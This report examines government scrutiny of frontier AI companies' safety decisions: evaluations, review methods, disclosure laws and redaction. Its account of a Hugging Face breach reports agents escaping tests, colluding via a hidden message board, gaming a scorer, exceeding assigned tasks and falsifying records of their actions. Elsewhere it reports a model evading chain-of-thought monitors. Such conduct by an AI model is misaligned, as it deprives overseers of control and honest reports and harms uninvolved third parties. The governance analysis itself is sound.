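# Government scrutiny of frontier AI companies' safety decisions: disclosure, audit access and the power to block a release

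## How a frontier AI company decides that a model is safe enough

Frontier AI companies are the few that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For every model, a company makes a series of safety decisions about whether the risks are low enough to continue training it, let its own staff use it, release it to customers and, later, keep it available. Government scrutiny means that a public authority, or an examiner working for one, checks the evidence and reasons behind a safety decision and, in the stronger forms, can delay or overrule it.

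Companies most often test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers faster. They also look for signs that a model will act against its instructions, whether or not a malicious user is prompting it to.

### The safety framework

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it does when a model crosses one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and California law now requires large developers to publish one.

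Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) centres on a table that matches model capabilities with protections. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, paid searches for weaknesses and tighter security. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

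A company can change its own safety framework. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations.

### Testing a model against a threshold

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published dated accounts of several decisions as it made them. Those accounts include only what OpenAI chose to disclose.

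Companies base these decisions on capability evaluations, which test how much a model can do in a dangerous field. One evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 322 virology questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, and the model must pick all and only the true statements from a list. Thirty-six human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the experts' 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes.

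That adjustment for refusals can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but counting refusals as successes raised its score to 90%. Astra reached the threshold on three of the four tests for this level of biological risk. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to tell strong models apart, but it still treated Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution.

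OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which the company requires stronger protection. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is released, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

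On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, taking the more cautious reading of the evidence, it had concluded that Astra had reached the level. Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, though on a build that lacked some of the protections in the public version. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

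The scores inform a finding but do not settle it. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that reaching this conclusion confidently now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Training and use by staff

The earliest decision is whether to continue training, and in Astra's case an accident forced it. In July 2026, other OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its research systems, which OpenAI's *Pacing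 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says came at "great cost". Smaller runs resumed first. On 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, the company restarted a large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it was still holding back some experimental runs.

The next decision is whether employees may use the model. This internal deployment often begins well before release, and it carries its own risks because staff may give the model access to code and systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI introduced a test of whether Astra behaves as intended, and a version that fails cannot be used internally. A version that passes goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Software also monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and it pages the safety, security and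 research teams for the most serious alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company said this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's practice for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company can now stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

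### Safeguards, access and release

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a capability less likely. OpenAI needed safeguards for Astra against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added filters around the model, stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and a version of its internal monitoring that can halt a customer's task.

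Limiting who gets access is another safeguard. OpenAI first opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Other users got a more restricted version, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient for release. On 1 September it declared that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined that day to give a date for the general release. The release came two days later.

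OpenAI released Astra with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card includes findings both for and against releasing the model. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and that it could evade the company's monitors in some tests that instructed it to try. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release, reported that Astra kept to set constraints on its written reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, the tests most relevant to the danger. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI answered that the evasions came largely from tests that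 told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may well be right, but the public could not examine the full argument until the day the model came out.

OpenAI also revised the card on 9 September, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September, to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A system card is therefore a poor substitute for the decision record, meaning the evidence, options, dissent and reasons behind a safety decision as written down at the time.

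The last decision is when to withdraw a model, which the written policies cover in the least detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares nine elements across companies, including conditions for halting development and deployment plans, but withdrawing a model already on the market is not a separate element. Anthropic comes closest to a regular check through its Risk Reports, which cover models already in public use and in which it must explain whether the benefits still justify the risks.

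### Who signs off

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The two officers then approve it, decide how to proceed with development and deployment, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, so this review can come months after the company has decided to use a model internally.

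OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. How many staff support this process is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

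Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the minimal abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. In the February 2025 version, the company left approval to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, which reviewed the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.

At all three companies, insiders ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but it is required to use them only if the Trust asks, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much to support a judgement.

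### Why outsiders want to check

The company holds nearly all the evidence about a model's safety. It chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Outside testers examine models, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks cover a company's governance or whether it follows its own safety framework (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025). They add that internal use of unreleased models remains largely outside these checks.

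The company also gains from release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, and they argue that competition rewards speed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to follow its recommendations for the industry unless other developers do too. It says that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. There is some evidence that a company will slow down despite this pressure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, announced this within a day, and delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the delay was long enough.

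Much of the risk falls on people who have no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to be a target when OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have contained them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The paper also asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Anthropic's policy goes further, stating that third parties should probably determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

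Anyone who set out to check a decision like the one on Astra would need five things:

- information about what the company knew when it decided, including any results and objections that it left out of the system card;
- access to the model, with its safeguards on and off, and to the records and staff behind the published scores;
- an examiner who understands such models and does not depend on the company's goodwill;
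- a standard more definite than "sufficiently minimize", so that two examiners with the same evidence would tend to reach the same answer;
- a power to act when examiner and company disagree, from demanding another test to holding up the release.

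## Reviewing a model, a process or a decision

An examiner checking a safety decision can review the model, the company's process or the decision itself. Each review needs different evidence, and a company can pass one and fail another.

In a model review, the examiner asks what a system can do and how it tends to behave. The findings apply only to the model version, safeguards and setting examined. The UK's AI Security Institute carried out a model review when it tested Astra before release.

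In a process review, the examiner checks whether the company followed its procedure, which may be one it wrote itself or one imposed by law. Most of the evidence is paperwork, such as test reports, minutes and signatures. The examiner can do much of this without deep knowledge of the model, but must know exactly what the procedure required.

In a decision review, the examiner asks whether the people who made a choice had good enough grounds for it at the time. The examiner considers what they knew and what they could easily have found out, but not what came to light only later. Including what they could have found out prevents a company from passing the review by not looking. The main evidence is the decision record.

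Suppose a company skips a test that its safety framework requires, and the model turns out to be harmless. The model would pass review, but the process would fail. The decision to release was also bad, because nobody knew at the time that the model was harmless. Another company might run every required test and still release a dangerous model because none of the tests covered the danger. In that case, the process would pass review and the model would fail. Whether the decision was bad would depend on whether staff had reason to suspect the gap in the tests.

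A decision can also be good even though the process or the model fails. An engineer who sees a test going wrong at night and stops it without the required permission has broken the procedure but made the right choice. A company can test a model thoroughly, leave a wide margin for error and release it in good faith, and months later a researcher may still discover a way of prompting it that nobody had thought of.

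Governments have most reason to worry about a company following a sound process and still making a bad decision, because safety frameworks leave so much to judgement. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology despite its doubts about two of the tests. If it had used those doubts to justify a lower classification, a reviewer checking only the process might have found no fault with it.

### A hypothetical decision record

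Imagine a company that has announced a new model for 10 March. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and the head of safety must approve each release. The file on this release contains five entries:

- 1 March: the model solves 94 of the 200 tasks, or 47%.
- 2 March: the testers note that they allowed one hour per task, and that an earlier model gained six percentage points when they allowed four.
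- 4 March: a security researcher writes a memo recommending a longer test before release, which would take eight days.
- 5 March: the sales team confirms that customers expect the model on 10 March.
- 6 March: the head of safety approves release without the extra safeguards, giving as the reason that the score is below the threshold.

A model reviewer would distrust the 47% result. If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the hacking problems that matter, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish this model from one at the threshold. The reviewer would repeat the test with more time and might get 53% or 46%. The reviewer would learn about the model from either result, but neither would reveal the memo.

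A process reviewer would find little wrong, because the company ran the required test, the score fell below 50%, and the right person signed. The release passes this review unless the framework also requires a written answer to objections, in which case the company broke the framework by leaving the memo unanswered.

A decision reviewer would read the entries together. The head of safety had a score three points below the threshold, a known weakness that might account for six points, and a proposal that would have settled the matter with a two-day delay. The stated reason addresses none of this, so the approval is hard to defend even if the model scores 46% on a later test. It would be easier to defend, even after a later score of 53%, if the head of safety had explained why the earlier model's gain was unlikely to recur or had added the safeguards anyway.

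Everything in this last review depends on the file. Without the testers' note and the memo, the same approval looks routine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and the incident showed how reviews of a model, a process and a decision can differ. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

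Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a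 way to fool the automated scorer.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's own investigation suggested instead that they were looking for the answers to the test. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

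METR's review was a model review, and it did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI also chose the range of dates that METR could examine. METR could therefore learn a great deal about what the agents did, but it could not determine whether OpenAI should have been running the test that week.

The best public evidence on that question is OpenAI's own technical report, which appeared on the same day as METR's. It gives these dates for what staff noticed and did:

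| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Cybersecurity tests were still running a month later |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
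| 5 July | Responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened access |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that their agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

A process reviewer might approve of the response on 27 June, when the alarm worked, responders traced the alert to the message board, and the staff on duty gave their advice. The process was weaker at informing leaders. OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance, although the responders knew about it and another team had seen it in use in May. A process reviewer would want to know whether any procedure required the responders and that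 team to report what they knew to those leaders.

OpenAI's choice to resume testing on 7 July matters most to a decision reviewer. The company had some good reasons to resume. It had blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the agents later escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known of. But before testing resumed, staff had seen agents get past their limits three times in six weeks, and blocking one route does little to stop a model that keeps looking for others. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

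A decision reviewer would have to settle how much hindsight anyone needed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also discovered that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. That counts against the decision of 7 July only if staff knew it by then or could easily have found it out.

### Staff warnings and lawsuits

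The dissenting memo and the launch date in the hypothetical file have real counterparts. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this in September, and Business Standard carried the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

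The employees also told the newspaper that no new security measures followed, though only their word supports this. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes OpenAI's response that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to the summary, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, are the main decision-makers on day-to-day security. A decision reviewer would start with those two and ask what extra monitoring the employees had wanted and how long it would have taken to set up.

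Employees will write such memos only if they think it is safe. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October, three people OpenAI had just dismissed said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be less willing to put objections in writing, and decision records would then leave some objections out.

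State officials began asking questions soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent a letter on behalf of several states on 4 August. Alabama issued a subpoena twenty days later and announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

A public interest law nonprofit sued on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running out of control, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's chronology partly supports this, since staff had seen earlier escapes. But the company says nobody there connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

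California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges the company's decision, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also challenges the process, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and accuses the company of misleading the public about both. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

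According to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The gap does not prove concealment, because the totals depend on what each side counts as an incident. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

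### Why a release review would have missed it

Most proposals for government scrutiny focus on the release of a model. Even a strict release review would probably have missed the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The research model behind most of the attack was never a candidate for release, so no one would have submitted it for review. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but its agents ran in the test without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, an examiner could have correctly passed the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learning anything about the danger.

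That danger also came from things a release reviewer has little reason to inspect, including the barriers around the test environment, the alarms, and the on-call person's authority to stop a run. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, a relative of Astra that OpenAI also did not intend to release, gained high-level control over parts of the company's research infrastructure.

Oversight therefore has to cover internal deployment, and the rules have to define that term to include tests and training runs. OpenAI's policy treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, so a law that covered only staff use of models could leave out the setting where this attack began. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, since it requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. As 杨 noted, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models left test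 environments and attacked outside systems.

Companies switch safeguards off to find out how dangerous a model is, and they can reasonably object that they might test less or later if every test needed outside approval. Approving each run would also be difficult because there are so many, with OpenAI's experiments of 8 July alone launching tens of thousands of agents. But an examiner would only need to review the conditions for a whole class of tests, such as how well the company has isolated them, who watches them, and which warnings require someone to stop a test. Proposals to test models before internal use go further than this.

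### Before the act and afterwards

A review before a company acts can prevent harm, but the examiner has little evidence to judge by. On 7 July, nobody could have told OpenAI about the flaw that its agents were about to find. An examiner who knew about the events of May and June could still have insisted that OpenAI add a second, independent barrier, or tell the leaders of incident response about the message board before the tests resumed. This would have worked only if OpenAI had passed those warnings on to the examiner, and some of them had not reached its own leaders.

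Reviewers have far more to examine afterwards. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. It also worked under limits that no official investigator should accept. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR judged that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. There was also so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

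METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. But it admitted that, while drafting its report, it was aware that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers again. METR has since called for fuller investigations, in which independent researchers would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that such investigations could take weeks or months.

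Anyone who reviews a decision after it has led to harm knows the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. A dated record of the decision is the best protection against this hindsight bias, for the company as much as for the public.

Courts can demand documents and sworn testimony, which METR could not. But they are slow, and a company facing a lawsuit has reason to say less. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court also decides a narrower question than a decision reviewer would. The judge in San Francisco must determine whether OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law or created a public nuisance, and a company can make a poor decision without doing either.

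The penalties may not deter a company of OpenAI's size. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be about $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The greater threat to the company is a court order to change how it develops and tests its models. Such an order would come too late for Astra, which OpenAI released eight days after METR published its findings and more than ten weeks before California sued.

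## What companies must disclose, and to whom

Disclosure laws require a company to hand over specified information on a fixed schedule, or within days of a specified event, without being asked. A subpoena, by contrast, is used only after someone suspects a problem. Until recently, companies chose what to tell officials. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two voluntary promises. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, while Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to share information" with the authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made some of this reporting compulsory.

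### Four audiences

A company can disclose information about a safety decision to the public, to a regulator in confidence, to officials with security clearance or to a legislature. Each can use it in ways the others cannot.

When a company discloses information publicly, it reaches people whom no official would think to consult. Researchers can compare one company's figures with another's, customers can switch to a competitor, and people who might be harmed can protect themselves. But none of them can demand more than the company has published, and a company cannot safely publish details that would help an attacker.

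A regulator can receive sensitive technical details in confidence, ask follow-up questions and seek penalties, but the public then has to trust that the regulator reads what it receives. Officials with security clearances can also compare a company's findings with secret intelligence, such as whether a terrorist group is already trying to build a weapon that the company's model could help with. They may be unable to share their conclusions, even with a state regulator. A legislature needs technical secrets less, but it needs to know what keeps going wrong because it can change the law, fund the regulator and call executives to testify.

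In late May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board. If OpenAI had announced this, Hugging Face could have watched for intruders. A regulator could have asked which tests were still running, and cleared officials could have checked whether foreign hackers knew of the same weakness. Legislators might have noticed that their laws did not clearly require anyone to report it.

### The duties

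The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, its use of outside testers, its security, and how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,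 or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The hypothetical company whose model solved 94 of 200 hacking tasks could meet these duties without revealing much about its decision. It would summarise the test in its report and give the result, which was below the threshold. SB 53 does not expressly require the company to show anyone the testers' note about the time limit or the memo that recommended a longer test. Leaving them out might make the report misleading, which the law forbids, but only someone who knew about the note or the memo could tell that the report was misleading.

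New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53, but goes further in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must also pay for the office and file a statement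 of who owns them and whom officials should contact.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit to the duties that California imposes. It also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily. The duty to publish a framework begins in 2028.

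The European Union requires companies to disclose more to officials and less to the public. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Regulators presume that a company following the code obeys the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance another way.

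The main document under the code is the Model Report, which describes the model, its systemic risks and what the company has done about them. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California allows a company to publish its report at the moment of release, so outsiders may have no time to object. But the EU code requires a public summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

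The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would create similar federal duties, with reports going to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also override closely related state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which names all three. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

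| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
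| What the public gets | Framework, and a report with each model | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Same as Illinois |
| What only officials get | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Same as California | Same as California | Full Model Report and incident reports | Same as California, plus unredacted copies |
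| Internal deployment | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | No Model Report until a model goes on the market | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 72 hours |
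| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The three state laws and the federal bill also set a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The bill would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that spends billions on training before it has many customers could fall below the states' revenue threshold but not the federal one. However, the Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train strong models with less computing power, more of those models could be exempt from every duty in the bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but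 only the legislature can change them.

The bill is also more lenient about false statements. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. The bill forbids them only in transparency reports, and only if the company knew they were wrong.

### Internal use and incidents

The quarterly summaries are the only regular information state officials receive about models inside a company. They would have been a weak safeguard in the summer of 2026. Less than two months passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. Companies must also summarize only the assessments they have made. None of the three state laws defines "internal use", and a company could argue that a hacking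 test is research rather than internal use.

Incident reports are faster, but the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to copy it) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

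It is doubtful whether the attack on Hugging Face meets that definition. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The best argument for including it is that some agents falsified records of their own actions during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsified records did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 may not have required a report on any of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges.

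The FRONTIER bill would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it caused an injury. If the alert of 27 June qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, a week before it resumed its tests. That would have given an official time to ask what had changed. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether an event qualified.

The sponsors have tightened these clauses since their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with the state laws and found that it had a 15-day deadline and a definition that left out deception by a model. The July bill shortens the deadline to 72 hours and adds deception to the definition.

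The EU requires more than the American state laws after a company's first report of an incident. Companies that sign the EU's code must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. The state laws allow a company to amend its first report but do not require it to. Under SB 53, the first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

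Legislatures will learn about incidents mainly from annual reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce these from January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois emergency agency from 2029. All three must combine incidents and remove company names. There are so few frontier developers that an office will struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved. California's officials can also send individual incident reports to the legislature, and they should do so for serious cases.

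### Redaction

The three state laws allow a company to redact parts of a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. It does not automatically have to show that text to officials. In Illinois, the outside auditor can read the full text, but officials who ask for the audit report receive a redacted copy.

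The FRONTIER bill would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a company publishes with redactions. But the bill is unclear about audit reports, because one clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted version and another appears to require the full one. The bill would also let companies redact material to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", a new ground that could cover almost any description of a safeguard.

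An official who has both versions can check how a rival or an attacker could use each missing passage. Suppose the hypothetical company publishes its score of 47% but blacks out the 200 tasks, the one-hour limit on each task and a trick that testers used to get past the model's refusals. Publishing the tasks would spoil the test, because developers could train later models on the answers. Publishing the trick would help attackers, at least until the company had fixed the weakness. But the time limit would help neither rivals nor attackers, and readers need it to judge the score. The official should make the company restore the time limit and ask it to publish the trick once it no longer works.

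A regulator with limited staff could check a random sample of redactions, then check more at companies that fail. Judging some redactions will require technical knowledge, because a figure that is harmless on its own can be revealing when combined with others.

State officials have a harder time checking redactions. An attorney general could subpoena the full text and argue in court that the published document broke the law, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary. New York's office may be able to avoid this problem with a rule requiring companies to send it unredacted copies.

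### Whistleblowers

Officials can see that something is missing when a company redacts a passage, but not when it leaves out a failed test altogether. They will probably hear of the test only from an employee.

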